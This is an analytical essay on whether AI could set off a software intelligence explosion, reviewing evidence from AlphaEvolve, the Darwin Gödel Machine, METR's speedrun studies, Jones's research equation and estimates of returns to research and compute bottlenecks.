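The nanochat project gives another rough check. It matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess at the factors that multiply to this total: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the code to the chips, and 8-fold from data. Its author has never trained a language model, so the split deserves little weight. But the hardware share comes from a measured price trend, and removing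 it leaves a 100-fold gain from software. That is a seventh of the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues cite for matching GPT-2's prediction error, so even for one much-studied model, the estimated gain depends heavily on how performance is measured.

Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure about the size of its 2026 training runs supports this. Data also explains this rise, which scale-dependent algorithms can't. The rise is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve AI on a fixed number of chips, but the companies' total compute was also growing, and they could use it for experiments and for producing data.

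### Gains that run out and gains that can continue

Removing duplicated text from a training collection helps only once, because afterwards none is left. Filtering out poor pages has a similar limit. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are different selections from Common Crawl, a single archive of the web, and developers can't keep improving the data just by selecting from a fixed archive. With enough compute, filtering may even do harm. Forethought cites a paper claiming that developers then do best not to filter at all.

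In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the gain. Distillation also doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could use it to run many more AI researchers, but would need another method to make the best of them more capable.

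Training environments look more promising. An environment is a task or simulated workplace, such as a copy of a shopping website or a program to rebuild, with a way to check whether the model succeeded. Developers can keep making harder environments, AI can help write and test them, and a better model can attempt tasks that were too hard for its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues think that automation could increase the supply of such data and that developers have only begun to learn how to build environments well. Automated researchers might also speed up work on pretraining data, since much of that work consists of trying different selections and keeping the best.

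Millidge sees the same effort as a reason to expect slower progress. If developers must pay experts to cover every skill, models still can't learn efficiently for themselves. Covering all of human knowledge this way would be slow and very expensive, and Millidge doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

Improving data would also become harder once AI surpasses human experts. Developers now do it largely by drawing on what skilled people know or have already built, but AI beyond that level would have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought accepts that this would slow progress but argues that it wouldn't prevent acceleration, because every later round of improvement would be slowed by about the same proportion. If each round would otherwise take 25% less time than the last, and creating data makes every round 50% longer, each round still takes 25% less time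 than the last. The argument fails if the slowdown keeps growing. In this example, the rounds would stop getting shorter if the total work per round rose by a further third each time.

One reason to expect a steady handicap is that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so reinforcement learning can continue after AI has surpassed the experts. This works well for mathematical proofs and faster code, which a computer can check quickly. It works less well for judging which research direction to pursue, because checking the AI's choice may take a large training run.

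## What AI systems have gained by redesigning themselves in experiments

Researchers have already let AI systems improve parts of their own software where a computer can check changes quickly. In most of these experiments, a language model proposes a change to some code, a program tests the new version, and the system builds on the versions that score well. The experiments differ mainly in which code the AI can change.

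### A faster kernel and a slightly faster training run

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. A person gives it a starting program and an automatic way to score new versions. The models then propose edits, and the system stores the scored programs in a database and picks earlier attempts for the models to build on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, found that building on earlier attempts worked significantly better than giving the models the same starting program each time.

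One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve could rewrite only the rule that chooses the block size. Its new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule human experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed several months for this kind of work.

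These two percentages show that the kernel accounted for only a small part of training time. Suppose training takes 100 hours. Making the kernel 23% faster cuts its running time by 18.7%, since 1/1.23 is 0.813. If this saves one hour, the kernel must have taken about 5.3 hours originally, so even eliminating its running time would save only 5.3 hours. A second 23% speed-up would save 0.8 hours and a third 0.7, because each leaves less kernel time to cut.

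A 1% saving is also small compared with ordinary progress. If software efficiency triples every year, it rises by 1% about every three days. If research productivity rises as the 0.37 power of effective compute, a 1% increase in effective compute makes the next model only about 0.4% more productive as a researcher.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Novikov and colleagues plot AlphaEvolve's test progress against the fraction of the compute budget used, so the curves don't show the gain per dollar. They call the gains for AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and say the feedback takes months to reach its next version.

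Other companies have since gained more than Google, probably because Google's engineers had already optimised their own code heavily. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made its molecular models about four times faster to train and run. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, which would be more relevant to the self-improvement loop.

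### Growth spurts

The kernel example is a mild case of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose that training requires two processes whose compute costs add up, and that AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose training uses 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes. When AI doubles the efficiency of the second process, the total falls to 75 units and overall efficiency rises by 33%. A second doubling reduces the total to 62.5, a further gain of 20%, and a third reduces it to 56.25, a gain of 11%. The total can't fall below 50 however much AI improves the second process, because the first still uses 50 units.

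Progress can accelerate while the second process is still a large part of the cost. The acceleration ends once the first process accounts for nearly all of the cost, unless AI learns to improve that process too. A limit on the second process's efficiency can end the acceleration sooner. If the process were already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency could double only once.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where testing a change takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures.

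### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested the changes instead.

The system started with a single coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those that had scored well and had few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. The language model's parameters and the procedure for choosing agents never changed.

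After 80 rounds of redesign, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate experiment, the score on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench gain averages about 0.4 percentage points per round, but the first and last scores alone don't show whether later rounds contributed less.

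Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and that version improved less. This is their best evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents, as well as better at the test. But the researchers had deliberately made the first agent simple. The system's discoveries included better editing tools, ways of handling long texts and having one attempt review another, all of which human developers also build into scaffolds. So the 30-point gain is weak evidence of how much an already good scaffold could improve.

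*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other self-modifying agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two more, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the AI can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

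### Agents that do training research

An agent can also work on the code that trains a model. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training of a small model the size of GPT-2, testing each change for about five minutes on one chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that in about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. The tests would have used about 58 hours of chip time, or around five hours for each 1% reduction, not counting the computing used to run the agent.

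Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but that they weren't groundbreaking research. Most were adjustments to settings. Changing the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) also helped, so a little of the gain may have been luck.

Code that many people have already optimised is harder to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) reviewed its first 77 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Four were credited to a human and an AI agent together. Two of those four brought gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%, whereas Muon, a human contributor's new rule for adjusting parameters, cut training time by 21% and spread to much larger models. But one agent noticed that the compiled code had been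 ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR cautions that many recent human records were just as modest, and that the teams hadn't disclosed how much compute their agents used.

In July, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the speedrun and measured their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make equal progress on the same problem. Agents make more progress than people below that budget and less above it. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in wages, for each 1% gain.

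Six models then worked alone on record 78 for up to five days, with 32 chips and a budget of $10,000 each. For most of them, running experiments took up 70–90% of the cost. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

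The agents' gains shrank sharply as they spent more. GPT-5.5's horizon of $2,300 means that it had gained about 0.92% after spending that amount. METR also calculated horizons assuming that people need $10,000 for each 1%, and GPT-5.5's was $9,400, which corresponds to a gain of 0.94%. Quadrupling its spending therefore added almost nothing to its gain. By contrast, METR found that the human cost of another 1% stayed roughly constant while contributors halved the training time.

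The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. He rejected some changes because they were fitted too closely to the exact target, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by measuring how long each step took.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, the horizons would fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, and the starting code already contained some improvements by agents. Starting from much older code caused a different problem, because the models remembered later records and reused them. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so today's agents would probably do better.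 The study didn't measure how much agents help people who work alongside them.

### Why a fixed agent runs out of improvements

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but it can't reach the high ones. Their equation for the share of apples left on the tree is

remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

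Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers the improvements that both humans and agents can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find.

Suppose an agent can reach 40% of the improvements. People find about a tenth of what remains for each $1,000, and the agent finds those within its reach five times as fast. If each works alone, the equation gives:

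| Spending | Found by people | Found by the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $4,400. A laboratory that could use both the agent and people should switch to people earlier, after about $2,000, because by then the next dollar achieves more when spent on people. A second copy of the agent doesn't help much, since it can find only the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-optimised problem before getting stuck.

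A better model can make more improvements before it stalls, so each new generation should bring a burst of improvements followed by another plateau. Overall progress might still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve. The basic account leaves out these human discoveries and the limited supply of compute for experiments.

### Testing a loop that trains new models

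The apple-picking model assumes that a fixed agent will run out of improvements, so a plateau in one agent's gains isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion. The important question is how much further the next agent can reach. Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which each generation picks every apple within its reach, and the harvest determines the reach of the next. Progress then sustains itself, without further human work, if

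f(λ) × β > 1,

where f(λ) is how many new improvements a little more reach would expose, and β is how much reach each improvement adds. If one more unit of reach exposes three improvements, and each adds 0.4 units to the next generation's reach, one unit becomes 1.2 and the gains grow. If it exposes only two, one unit becomes 0.8 and the gains die away. Cunningham and Shetty offer this as a proof of concept and don't estimate either number.

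Someone who expects an explosion can fairly object that a fixed model rewriting its scaffold is a poor test of the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues left the training of new models to future work because it would take a lot of compute and make the system much more complex. AlphaEvolve's improvements do feed into the training of later Gemini models, but the reported saving was too small to make much difference to them. Because the Darwin Gödel Machine's underlying model stayed fixed, its jump from 20% to 50% isn't good evidence that an explosion will happen either.

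METR's comparison of different models comes closer to a proper test. GPT-5 gained nothing on the speedrun and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, which shows that better models do more useful research. But human researchers did much of the work of developing GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models' research would be enough to produce a better model.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes to it. The paper notes that a fixed improver can produce a series of better agents without getting better at improving them. A fair test of whether the improver also gets better would therefore have to let each generation change the training recipe, the data and the scaffold, train a successor, and hand the research over to it. The chips would have to stay the same, and people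 couldn't contribute ideas.

Researchers would then give every generation the same budget to improve software that none of them had seen before. They would also need to keep the first generation working on its own scaffold and tools, with as much compute as its successors received, to check that any gains came from better researchers rather than more research. If each generation achieved more than the last, and the margin kept growing, this would be good evidence of a self-sustaining loop. The test would have to run for several generations, because a growth spurt could produce one or two good rounds.

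Such a test would be slow and expensive. Small models are cheap to train but can't do the research, and a leading model takes about three months to train, so four generations would take about a year of training alone. A company could run a cheaper version by starting every generation from the same pretrained model and repeating only the post-training. This would leave out any gains from better pretraining, but it would show whether a model can train a better researcher than itself, and whether that researcher can do the same.

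## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them

Economists can estimate whether automated research could sustain itself by looking at how much human research past improvements took and how quickly that amount has been growing.

### Jones's research equation

Most estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth:

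dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures how much faster research progresses when a laboratory adds researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

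The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λA^(−β). At β = 0, a fixed staff could keep improving the software by the same percentage for ever. At β = 1, their growth rate halves every time the software doubles, and at β = 2 it falls to a quarter. (At β = 1 they still add the same absolute amount every year, so ideas get harder to find only in the sense that each further percentage point takes more work.)

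The exponents λ and β determine how quickly a laboratory must add researchers to keep software efficiency growing at a steady rate. Each time efficiency doubles, the laboratory needs 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so this factor is 2^(1/r). For each doubling, the laboratory needs 41% more researchers at r = 2, twice as many at r = 1, and four times as many at r = 0.5.

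The equation assumes that λ and β stay constant, and Forethought gives a reason this might be roughly true. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and researchers solve the easy ones first. Each doubling of total effort then solves about the same number of new problems. If each solution improves the software by a similar percentage, every doubling of total effort brings the same number of doublings in efficiency. Manufacturing follows a similar pattern. Over several decades, the cost of transistors and solar panels has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of total production.

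Forethought admits that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect. The equation also can't describe a field that runs out of ideas, because, as Ord points out, it allows progress to slow but never to stop.

### How much harder ideas have become

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and two colleagues looked for evidence that β is above zero. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and found it falling sharply almost everywhere they looked. The best-known case is the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to sustain Moore's law.

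In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields. It fell at a similar rate in medical research on cancer and heart disease, where they measured progress by lives saved. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies in their sample.

New technologies might make up for these declines, as when electric power replaced steam. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at the whole US economy, where gains from new technologies would also show up. They found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while economic productivity growth had slowed, which meant that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

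They remark that a more accurate title for the paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The answer seems to be yes, but how much harder varies widely. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%, so r, the first number divided by the second, is about 5. For the US economy, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares productivity growth of 1.41% a year with research growth of 5.15%, which gives an r of only 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but in chips modest growth in research sustained very fast progress.

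These values of r are also too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which research labour grows but equipment doesn't. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which pay for both.

Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem with the US figures, which provide little evidence that research affects productivity at all. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 yearly observations give only about as much information as three for telling λ and β apart, and a statistical test couldn't rule out that λ is zero. It would be very surprising if research had no effect, so it's more likely that spending on intellectual property, which Bloom's team used to measure research effort, is a poor guide to the research that made the economy more productive.

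### When AI does the research

In Jones's original account, ideas get harder to find but growth continues because the population keeps growing and supplies more researchers. An automated laboratory has another source of researchers. Its research labour is

L = CA,

where C is the compute it uses to run AI researchers and A is how efficiently its software uses that compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

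dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

With a fixed stock of chips, C is constant, so this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p exceeds 1, meaning λ exceeds β, or equivalently r exceeds 1. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, but ideas have also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β.

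Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. At r = 0.7, β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next two take about 8 and 11 months. At r = 1.2, β is about 0.83 and each doubling takes 11% less time, so the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8 months.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If r is still 1.2 but λ is only 0.4, the next two doublings take about 5.7 and 5.5 months. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The laboratory still completes five doublings, a 32-fold gain, in about 300 days.

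### Estimates for software

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the equation treats human and AI labour alike. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. In computer vision (software that interprets images), efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. This gives an r of about 1.45.

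The shortcut can give a badly wrong estimate of r, because software can improve even when research effort isn't growing. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publish how many tests they run each day. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second, as the shortcut does, gives an r of 2.4. Fitting Jones's equation to the whole record gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

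They had much less data for other kinds of software, often just one average growth rate. They combined this data with a deliberately vague starting assumption, under which r could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 37, and calculated how far the data narrowed that range. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same approach for language models, and Chan and colleagues report their results.

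| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below it. The highest estimate, for logic-problem solvers that work out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, has very weak support. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of these solvers' efficiency, so they relied on another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that efficiency had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much practice a system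 needs, not how much compute.

The language-model estimate is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. But it depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing, which is highly uncertain.

Estimates of how sharply progress would accelerate are even less certain. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. But λ = 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ was supposed to account for duplicated work, which would make progress less than twice as fast. The data hardly constrain λ, and Erdil and colleagues' range for computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6. If r stays the same but λ is 1,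 each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

### Adjusting the estimates

Forethought started from Erdil and colleagues' figures and adjusted them for what they leave out. Because r compares growth rates, a measurement that misses half of the growth in software gives only half the true r. Most of the figures cover training efficiency and omit better post-training, better tools, and faster token generation. Forethought judged that including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double it again, since efficiency measures largely miss software that does something no earlier software could do. After these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

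It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more and more compute. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report with Daniel Eth, explains in an online comment that one adjustment accounts for the easy improvements that each increase in hardware had opened up. OpenAI had measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance, which avoids much of this effect, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Davidson therefore multiplied his estimate of 3 by 9/16, which gives about 1.7. He lowered it further because returns in most fields diminish more steeply than they have so far in software.

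Davidson's correction comes from image recognition, which is an odd basis for a claim about language models, but later evidence on language models points to a similar correction. Holding training compute constant multiplies the rate of progress by 0.54 in Forethought's calculation from the Gundlach experiments, compared with Davidson's 0.56.

The upward adjustments are harder to check because nobody has measured how much new capabilities should add to r, so doubling it to account for them is a guess. The final range of 0.5 to 2 runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it doesn't favour either side. Forethought still thought a software intelligence explosion was at least decently likely if AI automated all the research.

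### What the data miss

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their own estimates. Counting publications on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models use residual connections, for example, which let information skip layers of the network and came largely from computer vision. But counting every computer vision paper would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

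Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort inside one company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, r is about 0.96. If it grew tenfold each year, which Ho now considers most likely, r is 2. Uncertainty about software progress is therefore enough by itself to move the estimate from just below the threshold to well above it.

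The company figures also leave out university research that OpenAI used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

The data on output are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Researchers would need a more detailed record, like Stockfish's, to check whether the equation fits at all, so they have to assume that it does.

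Even perfect data might not solve the problem, because economists developed Jones's equation for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour might grow a thousandfold within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. This is a good reason to distrust its predictions for an enormous workforce, but a weaker reason to distrust them for the first few doublings after full automation.

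Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical work on the same records won't help much, and they propose experiments instead. One would separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms, since an explosion might be less likely if most progress came from data. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new training recipes was an experiment of this kind, though it used small models. Another proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, so that the results couldn't simply reflect better researchers attracting bigger budgets, and measure how many useful innovations each group found. Researchers could also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still help in large ones.

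The last experiment needs as much compute as a leading training run, so only a few companies could run it in full. They could improve the existing estimates much more cheaply by publishing what they already know. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### More researchers or better ones

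In the equation L = CA, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability, so Ord regards such models as a lower bound. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

Whether the model is too cautious depends on what A measures. A laboratory can run more copies of its models if they run more efficiently, but the estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, which improves the researchers rather than adding more of them. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how many extra researchers a better one is worth.

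Suppose research labour grows as A^c instead of in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if c × r > 1, rather than if r > 1. The rough figures from AI engineers' reports imply that a model's research productivity rises as about the 0.37 power of effective compute. If better software made each AI researcher more productive at this rate but didn't add more researchers, c would be 0.37 and r would have to exceed 2.7. Only the central estimate for logic-problem solvers is that high.

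If training and running both became more efficient at the same rate, the laboratory would get more researchers as well as better ones. Then c would be 1.37, and progress would accelerate at any r above 0.73. This assumption is closer to what has happened recently. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and they attribute a substantial part of the fall to software.

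Ord is therefore probably right that ignoring intelligence makes the model too cautious, as long as AI models keep getting cheaper to run. But 0.73 isn't a safe estimate of the threshold for r, because the model is too optimistic in other ways, such as assuming that AI researchers can make progress without more compute for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, the effective value of r falls to a third of the estimate, which would put their central estimates for all three fields below 1.

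## Whether a shortage of experimental compute stops the loop

Ho and Whitfill's calculation, which cuts r to a third, assumes that extra researchers always help at least a little. Many sceptics think a fixed stock of chips would limit progress more tightly. Researchers can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they have to test it, which takes compute. If a thousand researchers already keep all of a laboratory's chips busy, a million would spend most of their time waiting to use them. They could design better experiments, but once the designs were as good as possible, progress would depend on how many experiments the chips could run. As the easy ideas ran out, each improvement would take more experiments, so progress on the same chips would slow.

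### Substitutes and complements

Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he states it using the constant-elasticity production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to their starting levels. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other.

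Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like lorries and drivers, and adding more of one helps little without more of the other. Ho and Whitfill's calculation uses the borderline case, where σ = 1 and ρ = 0.

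Davidson gives the two inputs equal weight and holds compute at 1. With ρ = −0.2 and ten times the labour, L^ρ is 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.816, and raising that to the power −5 gives 2.8, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, the bracket falls to 0.5, and the speed approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Other values of ρ give these speeds:

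| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.2, it falls from 32 to 7.6 with the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill used.

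A ceiling of 32 would still allow a burst of much faster growth. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, unlimited AI labour arrives overnight, and each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. The next five doublings would take less than eleven months, compared with more than three years at the old pace. Growth would then be back at its old rate and still slowing.

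Continued acceleration is much harder to get. If AI labour grows in step with software efficiency, ρ is −0.2, and the weights are equal, progress accelerates at the start only if r exceeds 2. The threshold rises to 2.6 once labour has grown tenfold and to 5 once it has grown a thousandfold. The central estimate of r for language models was 1.9.

### Estimates from other industries

In a post that Davidson quotes, researchers at Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of less than six times the current speed. Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and he doubts that any of them apply to AI research. The studies often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. With twice the labour, the formula gives a speed of 1.41 at ρ = 0 and 1.40 at ρ = −0.2,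 a difference that no study of factories could detect. With a million times the labour, the speeds are 1,000 and 24.

He adds that estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually adapt to a new balance of labour and equipment. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research within weeks. A sceptic can answer that they would need the same chips to test any new way of doing research. Also, the weakness of the factory estimates isn't a reason to think ρ is close to zero, because it only leaves ρ unknown.

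Davidson argues more directly that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. But the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, and they expected experiments to remain a constraint. Because abundant labour is still limited, their guesses are compatible with a ceiling above 30, but also with a much lower one.

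### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices. A company trying to keep its research costs down will shift towards whichever input has become relatively cheaper, and it will shift further the more easily that input can replace the other. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the size of the companies' shift towards compute indicates σ.

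The paper's first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute relative to wages roughly triples. On this evidence, compute and labour are substitutes, and a shortage of compute does not put a ceiling on research progress.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of arithmetic operations, assuming that a useful experiment must be some fixed fraction of the size of a leading training run. If the price of compute halves while leading runs become ten times larger, an experiment at 1% of the size of a leading run costs five times as much. Companies that spend more on compute even as experiments become more expensive therefore seem unable to replace experiments with researchers. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative,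 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If σ is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, progress would also accelerate with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

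The two versions still disagreed (2.30 against −0.01) when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, where the wage data are best. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but the first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That is slightly below the threshold for substitutes, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of about 330.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio is wrong by a constant factor, their estimates of σ don't change. But a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so some of that equation's very close fit is automatic.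 The 2024 ratio is itself in doubt, since the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went into experiments implies nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs.

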